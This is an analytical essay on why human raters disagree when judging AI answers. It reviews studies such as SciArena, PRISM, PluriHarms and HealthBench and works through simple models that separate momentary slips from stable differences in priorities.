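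Readers agreed on the better story in only 51.9% of cases, barely above chance, but they had consistent, differing tastes and weren't simply guessing. One reader preferred the story from the newer "reasoning" model in 48 of 60 pairs, and another did so in only 22. The readers did not know which model had written which story, and the team randomised the order. If every reader had had the group's average 55% chance of choosing the reasoning model's story, a reader would have chosen it 48 times in less than one in a thousand attempts.

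Different weights explain only part of this, because the readers hardly agreed on the separate qualities either. Agreement ranged from 52.1% on narrative complexity to 59.1% on empathy. In the example of the researcher and the doctor, only the weights differ, but here most of the disagreement was already in the scores. Readers may have made mistakes, understood a word like "authenticity" differently, or first decided which story they liked and then favoured it on every quality.

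The estimated weights differed between readers. Two relied more on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave broadly positive weight to all the qualities. One version of the paper calls such trade-offs "coherent evaluative strategies rather than random disagreement". Another describes them as exploratory, which is more convincing because there were only seven readers and nobody tested the weights on new pairs. The stories were also close in quality. When an earlier team used the same five qualities to rate stories that differed more, alpha was about 0.72.

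*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) found a similar pattern in a different kind of text. Raters looking for signs of low-quality AI writing all counted wordiness as one, but they gave different weight to factuality, bias and coherence.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) compared how three mental health experts rated AI answers. One was much stricter than another, but strictness alone would not change which of two answers an expert prefers, because it lowers both scores. How the experts understood the qualities matters more. One expert's scores for empathy and boundaries nearly always rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.90), while another's were almost unrelated (0.05). Agreeing on weights would not have been enough for these experts, because they did not seem to be scoring the same things. According to the study, an average of their ratings may not reflect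 any expert's clinical judgment.

### What disputed pairs have in common

All of these studies used few raters. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead used two large collections of preferences between AI replies. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, raters preferred different replies and at least one had more than a slight preference.

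The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each collection and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each to check whether they agreed about the causes, and kappa was 0.59 and 0.58. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a dispute could have several causes. The table omits causes related to refusals, which were common in MultiPref but matter less for ordinary questions.

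| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of hot pots |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | Told to pretend to be a database server, one reply describes itself and the other shows a command prompt |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two bean recipes in the style of the poem *Jabberwocky* |
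| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Schrödinger's cat with more or less physics |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% | Invented facts or garbled text |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' mistakes. They say factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of disputes. They also train reward models that can recognise such disputes.

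Their list is a useful guide to what people might disagree about, but it does not show what caused these disagreements. The researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and replies without asking the raters, and a reply contains no evidence of a rater's fatigue or misclick. If someone meant to choose the 53-word reply but pressed the wrong button, a researcher who saw the split vote and the difference in length would probably blame verbosity. The category for errors counts disputes in which a reply contained a mistake, so it does not measure how often raters made mistakes.

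The study also needed to compare the disputed pairs with pairs on which raters agreed, because AI replies often differ in length and format whether or not people disagree about them. If 38% of undisputed pairs had differed just as noticeably in length, the 38% for verbosity wouldn't help explain why people disagree. Researchers who didn't know how the raters had voted could have labelled both kinds of pair.

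### When a difference in priorities is legitimate

A rater may vote for a short answer because they prefer short answers or because they overlooked a falsehood in the long one. Only the first reason is a difference in priorities, which the weighted sum represents as weights. In the second case, the rater has given the long answer the wrong score.

Suppose answer A in the first example recommends a dangerous dose and deserves 1 for factuality, but the researcher misses this and gives it 7. The researcher's total for A is then 7.8, when it should have been 6.0, which is less than B's 6.3. B is better by the researcher's own priorities, so the vote for A is an error.

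If the mistake in A were less serious and deserved a 3, A's total would be 6.6. The researcher could then notice the mistake and still prefer A for its completeness. Many people would accept that choice if the mistake were a wrong publication date, but not if it could harm a patient. They may think that no amount of completeness can make up for some mistakes. A weighted sum models that rule poorly because a high score on one quality can compensate for a low score on any other.

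It is hard to tell from votes alone whether a rater has different priorities or missed an error, because someone who often misses falsehoods will choose false answers about as often as someone who notices them but doesn't care. Xu and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers focused on concision partly because it was easier for them to judge than factuality or completeness. If so, some of what looks like a priority is a lack of knowledge, and the crowdworkers might have chosen differently with an expert's help.

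The obvious test is to show raters what they missed and ask them to choose again. The follow-up by Hwang and colleagues came closest. Experts sometimes switched to the LLM judge's verdict and sometimes called the difference subjective, which suggests that the disagreements included both errors and legitimate differences. But the follow-up concerned relevance, not truth, and it compared people with a machine. A near-expert who switched might also have deferred to a confident explanation rather than corrected a mistake.

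Defenders of averaging point out that whether a disagreement is legitimate also depends on the raters' instructions. Hwang and colleagues asked experts for their own preferences, but WebGPT's raters had to judge how useful an answer would be to the person who asked. A WebGPT rater who likes short answers could therefore be wrong to favor one if the asker wanted detail. When nobody knows what the asker wanted, raters have to guess, and their own tastes are likely to influence the guess.

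### Disagreement as something worth keeping

Some researchers think that legitimate disagreement has value in itself. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, write that early research on language technology discarded disagreement as noise, while later research used it as a signal that could improve systems. They want the field to treat it as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself, because it reflects the variety of human values.

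They exclude two things from legitimate disagreement. One is a rating given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, misunderstood instructions or trouble with the interface. The other is a tie, since raters who all find two answers equally good agree with each other. Legitimate disagreement includes differences in how people weigh accuracy, concision, empathy and tone. In one of their examples, raters disagree about whether a list of blue cocktails should start with the first recipe or a friendly introduction.

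Proponents of this view mainly argue that language models increasingly influence what people decide and believe. If developers train them on a single merged preference, the views of people outside the majority disappear. Even when only one decision is possible, proponents think the disagreement can be recorded, as when a divided court issues a binding majority ruling and publishes the dissenting opinions.

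The argument is strongest for questions about values, such as what counts as hateful. It is less clear why a taste for short introductions would be worth preserving for its own sake. For most long answers, a more practical reason justifies recording raters' priorities, whether or not variety has value in itself. The researcher and the doctor need different answers, and a model that always writes for one will serve the other badly.

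Both arguments apply only to disagreement that isn't error, and the authors admit that the two are still hard to separate. They say raters' explanations help but do not fully solve the problem. They also cite Zhang and colleagues as showing that pure rating errors account for fewer than 25% of disputes, but a study of prompts and replies cannot establish that.

Their advice on choosing raters does not depend on that figure. They compare collecting preferences to running a survey, and recommend that researchers decide whose views they want to represent and then recruit people from each relevant group. None of the studies of long answers described here did this. A study of five experts from a freelance platform might show that priorities differ, but not how common each set of priorities is among the people who will read the answers.

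## The view that many ratings record no settled preference

The error view and the priorities view both assume that a careful rater ends up preferring one of the two answers, and would prefer the same one next week. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Position*, arguing that researchers should ask whether the ratings they collected are preferences at all before asking how to combine them. For example, someone comparing two reports on sleep apnoea may never have considered whether a missing treatment is worse than a wrong figure, but gives a verdict anyway because the form requires one.

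### Four kinds of rating

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories by how much they reveal about what the rater values. The examples below come from PRISM, a collection of chats between 1,500 people and 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. In each example, one person gave different scores to the same reply.

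| Category | Example | Scores | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | Discard it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms one on the spot | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads or misunderstands | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
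| Genuine preference | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63, 85 | Train on it and keep differences between raters |

The neutral reply about West could seem balanced at one moment and evasive at the next. Genuine preferences should normally be more stable than that and should survive a change of wording, but Ghafouri and colleagues still count this one as genuine, though "uncrystallized", because people care about the topic and neither score is extreme. Measurement artifacts are much the same as the slips that the error view calls noise, so this view's new claims are mainly about non-attitudes and constructed preferences.

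### Answers without opinions

The idea of a non-attitude comes from political science. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by coin flip.

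People gradually changing their minds would not explain this. If they had, an answer from two years earlier should have predicted the latest answer better than one from four years earlier, but both predicted it equally well. Converse proposed that some people held a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random. If a share s of people have fixed opinions and the rest flip a fair coin, the share who take the same side twice is

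s + (1 − s) / 2

For 65% of people (13 in 20) to match their earlier answer, 30% must have a settled preference. The other 70% would have no opinion, and half of them, or 35% of the total, would match by luck. More than half of the people who looked consistent would therefore be guessing.

The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power. Converse estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on that question. The model fitted other questions less well, which he attributed to a few people who had really changed their minds.

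Converse argued that badly written questions did not explain the unstable answers, because people who had shown an interest in a topic without prompting gave much more stable answers to the same question. Other researchers have since argued that ordinary measurement error describes the data better. If Converse was right about interest, experts who rate answers in their own field should have more settled views than the average voter. But an expert on sleep apnoea can still have no opinion on how long an answer about it should be.

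### Preferences formed while answering

The idea of constructed preferences comes from psychology. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes a Las Vegas casino experiment with two bets. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. The experimenters also asked players the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one.

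Choosing seems to draw attention to the chance of winning, while pricing seems to draw it to the size of the prize. The players had real reasons for both responses, but how much weight they gave each reason depended on how the experimenters asked. This fits poorly with the weighted-sum account of overall preferences, which treats a rater's weights as fixed.

In another experiment in Slovic's review, 67% of people choosing between two road safety programmes picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. People gave the most important quality more weight when they chose than when they filled in a figure. Factuality might likewise count for more when raters choose between two long answers than when they score each one separately, although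 these experiments did not test that.

Slovic expects people to construct preferences when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, as many long research answers are. Economists eliminated casino-style preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but raters seldom work under such conditions.

PRISM also suggests that people's stated priorities only weakly predict their choices. Before chatting, participants rated how much they valued qualities such as factuality and creativity. After each chat, they rated how much the same qualities had mattered to their choice of reply. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two sets of ratings, though they note that the conversation, the models or the design of the task could be responsible.

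### Raters who answer different questions

One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another practical. Each can have a genuine and consistent preference, yet they will disagree because they are answering different questions. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance.

Showing raters the same item again cannot reveal whether they interpret a criterion differently from one another. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters, or testing statistically whether different groups use a criterion differently. It makes sense to model raters separately if they have different values, but if they only interpret "helpful" differently, researchers should rewrite the instructions.

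In practice, it is hard to tell whether raters have different priorities or are reading "better" differently. A doctor who prefers a short answer might put a high weight on concision, or might take "better" to mean "usable between appointments". Either way, the vote is the same. One test is to tell raters which meaning is intended and see whether they still disagree. This requires an intended meaning, and some studies leave that for raters to decide. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good, and Hwang and colleagues told their experts to follow their own preferences.

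### How often raters contradicted themselves

To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted those whose ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) differed by that much. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found gaps of at least 15 points in 240 of 673 pairs from that dataset (36%).

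Both counts include people who had good reason to give different scores. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical replies, and different replies can deserve different scores. The *PluriHarms* comparisons came from seven pairs of similar requests, and in four of those pairs the team judged one request more harmful. About 106 of the 240 gaps came from raters who gave that request the higher score.

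The team also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, which is difficult to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. An appendix gives 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683 at the same similarity threshold, and an inconsistency rate of 55%. These discrepancies make the PRISM rate hard to rely on.

The three *PluriHarms* pairs that the team considered equivalent are a better test of whether wording affects judgment. Scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 comparisons, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Large gaps were rarer for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives (5%) than for the reactor requests (24%).

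A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and at least one decision is debatable. In one pair, the first request asks how a security researcher would find an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the second asks for detailed steps. For another pair, the team treated a stated safe purpose as a reason for a lower harm score. A rater who applied that rule to the security pair would have counted as inconsistent.

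### The 44 repeated cases

In a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM gaps in which the message, the reply and the model were identical. That left 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes (57%), 14 as constructed preferences (32%), 4 as measurement artifacts (9%) and 1 as a genuine preference (2%).

These percentages do not measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, because the team selected only inconsistent cases. The team also classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because it could not think of a preference anyone might have about them. It cites the close match between content and category as support for the categories, but using content to classify cases made that match likely.

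Some of the 44 may come from a single turn rather than from ratings made at different times. After the opening message of a PRISM chat, participants rated two replies from the same model together, so they would have scored the same text twice if the model produced identical replies. Giving identical replies 100 and 50 is still strange, but it is weak evidence about whether a preference lasts.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

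Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests in *PluriHarms*. Inconsistency has another meaning here, because nobody rated the same request twice. The team grouped the requests by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency = variance of scores within a theme / expected variance of a random set of the rater's scores

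A value near 1 means that the rater's scores varied as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. Most raters averaged below 1, which suggests their judgments had some structure.

The measure can give high inconsistency scores to people with settled standards. Suppose two raters each apply a fixed rule to the same 20 requests. The strict rater scores the worst 15 requests at 90 and the other five at 10, while the lenient rater scores only the worst five at 90 and the rest at 10. One theme contains three of the worst five requests and two of the next ten. The strict rater gives all five a 90, for an inconsistency of 0. The lenient rater gives three 90s and two 10s, for an inconsistency of about 1.5.

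The team found that inconsistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and concluded that inconsistency biases verdicts towards leniency. Some of that link could come from the measure used.

The 18.6% figure is also uncertain. When simulated panels of five included only the more consistent half of the raters, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3%. When they included only the less consistent half, it changed for 11. The two counts together come to 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine them. Some verdicts would change however the raters were divided, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many would change with a random half of the raters, and they leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

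### How far this applies to long answers

None of these ratings were of long answers. Kirk and colleagues told the models in PRISM to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, and the *PluriHarms* raters saw only requests, without answers.

Pure non-attitudes are probably rarer for long answers than for greetings. Of the 44 repeated cases, 18 involved matters of opinion, contested values or specific tasks such as writing a story, and the team classified none of those 18 as non-attitudes. In the case closest to a long research answer, one person gave an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching (an outdoor treasure hunt) a score of 89 and then 15.

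Constructed preferences may be more common with long answers, because these give raters more qualities to weigh and more chances to notice different ones. Two earlier findings fit this. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, raters who disagreed read slowly and moved back and forth between the answers, and Wu's participants rarely noticed when they were defending a reply they had rejected. Neither study shows that raters would have reversed their choice if asked again, which would require repeat ratings of long answers.

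### Objections and replies

Some researchers would say that richer noise models can handle all of this, since a model can already include separate error rates for each rater and difficulty levels for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a single noise scale would not show whether to discard a rating because it records a non-attitude or rewrite a question because it is misleading. They add that standard noise models deal poorly with errors that lean in one direction.

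The second part of the reply is too strong. The Dawid–Skene method can correct a rater's habit of calling harmful requests harmless, just as it can correct a habit of picking the first answer. It handles missing preferences less well, because it assigns a true label to every item. The variant that infers ties and drops them comes closer to what Ghafouri and colleagues want, but it cannot distinguish a rater who finds two answers equally good from one who has no view.

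Another objection is that inattentive raters cause most of the inconsistency, and that attention checks would remove it. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persists among raters who pass such checks and rate clear cases consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. However, they give no separate figures for those raters, and over half of their 44 cases involved greetings, thanks or simple facts, which are very clear cases. Boredom explains a score of 10 for a polite greeting at least as well as the lack of an attitude does.

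They also recommend showing each rater at least 15 to 20 items twice. This adds about 5% to the cost of a task with thousands of quick ratings. But for reports that take 30 to 60 minutes each to rate, 20 repeats would take every rater 10 to 20 hours.

### Why averaging and modelling each rater could both fail

If three raters have no preference between two answers and choose at random, a majority vote still produces a winner. All three will agree on a quarter of such pairs, and under the error view those would count as the most reliable labels. Over thousands of pairs, random votes largely cancel out and mostly waste data. Votes that lean one way do more damage, and adding raters makes the resulting label more stable but doesn't make it reflect what anyone values. If raters without a settled preference pick the longer answer 60% of the time because its length stands out, a majority of nine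 will pick it 73% of the time, and a majority of a very large panel almost always will.

Modelling each rater separately avoids the majority vote but still assumes that each rater has stable preferences to model. Some evidence supports this assumption. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of toxic behaviour online gave higher harm scores, while more educated people gave lower ones. Purely random answers would not produce such patterns. But raters' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Most of the variation was between requests, which limited how much traits could explain.

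A model fitted to one person's votes will produce weights even if that person's priorities change from day to day. Suppose the doctor was in a hurry on the day of the study and chose short answers only for that reason. The model would record a preference for short answers, and an assistant trained on it would keep leaving out treatments that the doctor usually wants to read about.

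## Whether raters agree with themselves

Researchers can investigate why raters disagree by showing them the same two answers again later. A rater who misread an answer the first time may well change their vote, but a rater who prefers short answers should pick the short one again. Momentary noise therefore lowers both inter-rater agreement and self-consistency, which is how often a rater repeats their verdict, while stable differences in priorities lower only inter-rater agreement.

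The three invented panels from the discussion of agreement scores all had about 70% agreement, but repeat ratings would set one of them apart:

| Panel | Two raters agree | A rater repeats their own verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the worse answer 18% of the time | 70% | 70% |
| Half always want completeness and half concision | 70% | 100% |
| Nobody has a preference on 60% of pairs | 70% | 70% |

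Testing whether raters agree with themselves can't distinguish those who have no preference from those who make mistakes, because both contradict themselves. Such tests are also rare. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported self-consistency, most of them about machine translation.

### What one round of ratings leaves mixed together

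Generalizability theory, a branch of educational testing, divides the variation in scores into parts. Suppose raters score answers out of 10 and the average score is 6. A doctor gives a long answer about sleep apnoea 3.5, for four reasons:

- The answer is better than most, which adds 1 point. This is the item effect.
- The doctor marks everything half a point lower than other raters do. This is rater severity.
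- The doctor dislikes long answers, which costs this one 2 points. This is the rater-by-item interaction, where a rater's priorities belong.
- The doctor is tired today and overlooks a useful table, which costs another point. This is the occasion effect.

If many raters score many answers once each, their averages reveal the item effects and each rater's severity. These don't explain the doctor's remaining shortfall of 3 points, and the data can't show how much of it would recur if the doctor scored the answer again next week. Only a second score from the same doctor for the same answer can separate the interaction between doctor and answer from the effect of the occasion. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) has the same limit with student writing, where the interaction between student, task and rater also contains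 leftover error.

The problem is worse for overall preferences. Severity doesn't affect these, so nearly all disagreement falls into the part that mixes priorities with slips.

### Experts who repeated 94% of their votes

The inconsistent scores that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM and *PluriHarms* were for short replies and requests. The best evidence on long answers comes from *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a website where researchers ask questions about scientific literature and compare two long answers with citations. The 102 researchers in its first phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and took an hour of training. They could vote for either answer, a tie, or "both bad".

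To check the votes, the team picked 100 pairs of answers at random from each of four fields. A second expert with a similar background to the original rater judged each pair, and the original rater judged it again after at least two weeks. The table gives kappa in brackets. The last two columns are estimates from the simple model explained below.

| Field | Rater repeated own vote | Two raters agreed | Slip rate | Stable disagreement |
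|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 94% (0.91) | 82% (0.76) | 3% | 14% |
| Healthcare | 91% (0.89) | 87% (0.82) | 5% | 5% |
| Humanities and social science | 96% (0.94) | 78% (0.70) | 2% | 20% |
| Engineering | 93% (0.91) | 82% (0.75) | 4% | 13% |
| Average | 94% (0.91) | 82% (0.76) | 3% | 14% |

The model pretends that raters had only two choices. Each rater has a settled preference on every pair, but votes against it with probability e. Raters repeat a vote if they follow their preference both times or slip both times:

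repeat rate = (1 − e)² + e²

A repeat rate of 94% gives a slip rate of about 3%. Now let d be the share of pairs on which two raters' settled preferences differ. On the other pairs, the two agree as often as one rater repeats a vote, which is 94% of the time. On the pairs where their preferences differ, they agree only if exactly one of them slips, which happens 6% of the time:

agreement = 0.94 × (1 − d) + 0.06 × d = 0.94 − 0.88d

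Setting this equal to 82% gives a d of about 14%. Slips alone would have produced 6% disagreement, so they explain a third of the 18% the team observed, and stable differences explain the rest.

This counts against the simplest version of the error view, in which 82% agreement between raters implies that each rater has an error rate of 10%. If raters had made those errors independently each time they voted, they would have repeated only 82% of their votes.

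*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on a different task. Eight people rated pairs of AI answers from 1 to 5 on how similar they were overall, in meaning, and in form. When they saw a pair again, none of their 72 repeated scores moved by more than one point. Scores from two different people were more than one point apart in 16% to 22% of comparisons. But the repeats came in the same session, after as few as 12 other pairs, so people may have remembered their first score.

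### How far the estimate depends on its assumptions

Memory could also have made the *SciArena* raters look more consistent than they were. It could explain all the stable disagreement only if they remembered and repeated two thirds of their votes. That seems unlikely after two weeks, since the average rater had cast about 200. If they remembered a third, stable disagreement would fall only from 14% to 11%.

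*AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, contains a little evidence that people forget such choices. Weeks after a conversation, one participant tried to reproduce their own choices between pairs and got 60% right. They got 64% right when predicting the choices of six other people.

Some of the model's other simplifications matter more than others. Allowing for four voting options barely changes the estimate, which would be 13% even if raters with different preferences never matched by accident. Slips probably cluster on close pairs, where settled preferences are also most likely to differ. If raters repeated only 80% of their votes on the pairs in dispute, stable disagreement would be 20%. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 9% to 19% for all 400 pairs. With only 100 pairs per field, the true figure for healthcare, estimated at 5%, could be zero.

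A more serious problem is that only the original raters voted twice. They had presumably asked the questions themselves, while the second experts judged answers to someone else's questions and may have been less sure what the asker wanted. The second experts may therefore have voted less consistently, in which case some of the disagreement that looks stable was momentary. But to explain all of that disagreement, they would have had to vote against their own usual preference on 16% of pairs, about five times as often as the original raters did.

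The model also assumes that raters' standards stay the same between rounds. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a case where this assumption failed. Raters scored how subjective texts were, and on a subset of 250 texts, no two raters' scores had a correlation stronger than 0.24. When two of them scored those texts again, their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, which was higher than either rater's correlation with their own first scores. The two may have come to share an understanding of the task by the second round. For these scores, the model would give a negative figure for stable disagreement, which makes no sense.

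Nothing so odd happened in *SciArena*. A separate check by Zhao and colleagues suggests that both mistakes and defensible differences occur. Three of them reviewed votes from members of the public, with one reviewer per vote. Of the 133 votes they felt able to assess, they called 74% clearly reasonable and 9% wrong. They found the remaining 17% acceptable but thought another vote could also be justified.

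### People who repeated 68% of their choices

Other raters have been much less consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like an AI assistant to use what it remembers about them. Participants recruited on Prolific compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both answers in each pair, but it had personal details about the user, such as their habits, for only one. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68%).

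Participants repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones. They made the same choice again in 34 of 46 cases (74%) in which they had called one answer "much better", but in only 17 of 29 (59%) in which they had called it "slightly better". The team therefore used only strong preferences to train and test its reward model. Chance could easily produce a gap this large in such small samples, although it makes sense that strong preferences would be more stable. The result for slight preferences is also hard to distinguish from coin flips.

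In the two-choice model, a 68% repeat rate implies that people mistakenly chose the answer they liked less 20% of the time. Converse's model of survey answers fits that rate equally well if participants had a settled preference on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. At least four ratings per pair are needed to distinguish the models, because both predict three identical verdicts on 52% of pairs. With four ratings, participants would split their own votes 2–2 on 15% of pairs under the two-choice model and on 24% under Converse's.

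The team also compares its reward model's accuracy on strong preferences, 72.8%, with the 73.9% rate at which people repeated them. The model may have more room to improve than this comparison suggests. A 73.9% repeat rate implies that people choose against their settled preference in about 15% of these cases, so a model that knew their settled preferences would predict about 85% of their choices.

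Each participant judged answers to their own questions, so the study has no figure for inter-rater agreement and cannot show how much disagreement would persist if raters judged the same answers again.

### Why the two repeat rates differ so much

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 94% and 68%. The time between ratings makes the gap more puzzling. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which people became less consistent as the interval grew, so ratings made three days apart should have been more consistent than ratings made two weeks apart.

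Differences between the raters are a more likely explanation. Those in *SciArena* were trained researchers judging work in their own field, while the memory study used online participants on a 30-minute task. *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024) found a similar difference when an instructor and four undergraduates marked the same student answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The instructor's two sets of marks had a kappa of 0.82. The least consistent undergraduate's kappa was probably between 0.46 and 0.68, although the two most consistent undergraduates came close to the instructor. The study included only one instructor, so this comparison is limited evidence.

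Abercrombie and colleagues' own experiment also used online participants, and its results look more like those of the memory study. Sixteen people labelled 50 short texts for each of four tasks, then did so again two weeks later. They repeated 74.2% of their labels and agreed with one another on 66.7%. For spotting offensive language, a task with two possible labels, the figures were 74.4% and 68.3%. Under the two-choice model, these imply a slip rate of 15% and stable disagreement on about one text in eight. That level of stable disagreement is close to the 14% for *SciArena*. People in this experiment disagreed far more often overall, but most of the additional disagreement was momentary. The team chose texts that had divided earlier raters, so both kinds of agreement would probably be higher on ordinary texts.

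The pairs of answers also differed between the studies. *SciArena* draws two models at random from a pool that has grown to 47, and some are much weaker than others, so many pairs must have had a fairly clear winner. In the memory study, the same model wrote both answers. The team selected pairs in which personal details had substantially changed the content, but such a change doesn't necessarily make one answer better.

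Some participants may also have had good reasons to change their minds. One had asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. Three days later, that person no longer needed the answer and might have judged it differently. The scoring may also have been stricter, because moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" apparently counted as inconsistent. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

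### Physicians who judged each case once

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) looks for the sources of disagreement in a much larger set of ratings. HealthBench is a collection of health conversations that OpenAI uses to test language models. Physicians judged whether a model's reply met a particular criterion, for example about when to refer someone to emergency care. The 186 physicians made 60,896 yes-or-no judgments on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. Most cases had two raters, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

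The analysis divided the variation in these judgments into three parts:

| Source | Share of variance | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians say yes more often than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are easier to meet than others |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else |

Borgohain and Mariathas describe the residual as "case-level" and interpret it as disagreement about particular cases. That overstates the disagreement, because their model has no separate term for the case. If both physicians say yes to a good reply and no to a bad one, the difference between the replies ends up in the residual even though the physicians agree.

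Their figures allow a rough correction. With two yes-or-no judgments per case, the variance within cases is half the disagreement rate. A 22% rate gives 0.11, or about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for severity leaves about 59% of the total as case-specific disagreement. The other 23 points of the residual are differences between cases that physicians agreed about.

The share for physicians could be this small even if their priorities differed. A physician who approves only thorough replies could say yes as often as one who approves only brief ones, and neither would add to that share. Some lasting differences of this kind can still show up, because each physician made over 300 judgments on average. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed physicians to differ in how strictly they applied each criterion, the criterion's share halved, which suggests that around 8% of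 the variance comes from physicians' own standards for particular criteria.

No physician judged the same case twice, so the design cannot separate stable differences from momentary noise in the rest. Disagreement on 22% of cases could come equally well from physicians who share the same settled views but slip on 13% of their judgments, or from physicians who never slip but hold different views on 22% of cases. If they judged the same cases again, the first group would repeat 78% of their judgments and the second group would repeat all of them.

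Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge this limitation and call repeat ratings the highest priority for future work. They suggest momentary noise could make up 20% to 40% of the residual. They base this range on a study in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with atypical cells and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Those were unusually hard cases in a different task, so the range is little more than a guess.

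They did find one clear pattern. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations according to the kind of uncertainty involved:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing information or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the conversation left out something they needed to know. They disagreed no more often when medicine had no clear answer, perhaps because they could agree that a good reply should say so. These comparisons are between different conversations, so they don't show that adding the missing information to a conversation would reduce disagreement. The way the conversations were labeled also explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

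Missing information could cause either kind of disagreement. A physician who doesn't know a patient's age might assume an older patient every time and consistently disagree with colleagues who assume a younger one. Another might make a new guess each time and rate inconsistently.

### Mistakes that raters repeat

A rater can make the same mistake twice. Someone who believes the wrong figure in the long answer about sleep apnoea will probably still believe it two weeks later. A rater who always skims the end of an answer could miss the same error on every reading.

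Defenders of averaging can therefore accept the *SciArena* figures. Experts would also stably disagree on 14% of pairs if one answer in every pair were better and each expert consistently misjudged about 7% of pairs, independently of the others. Asking the same expert again would not correct those mistakes, but taking the majority judgment of several experts usually would.

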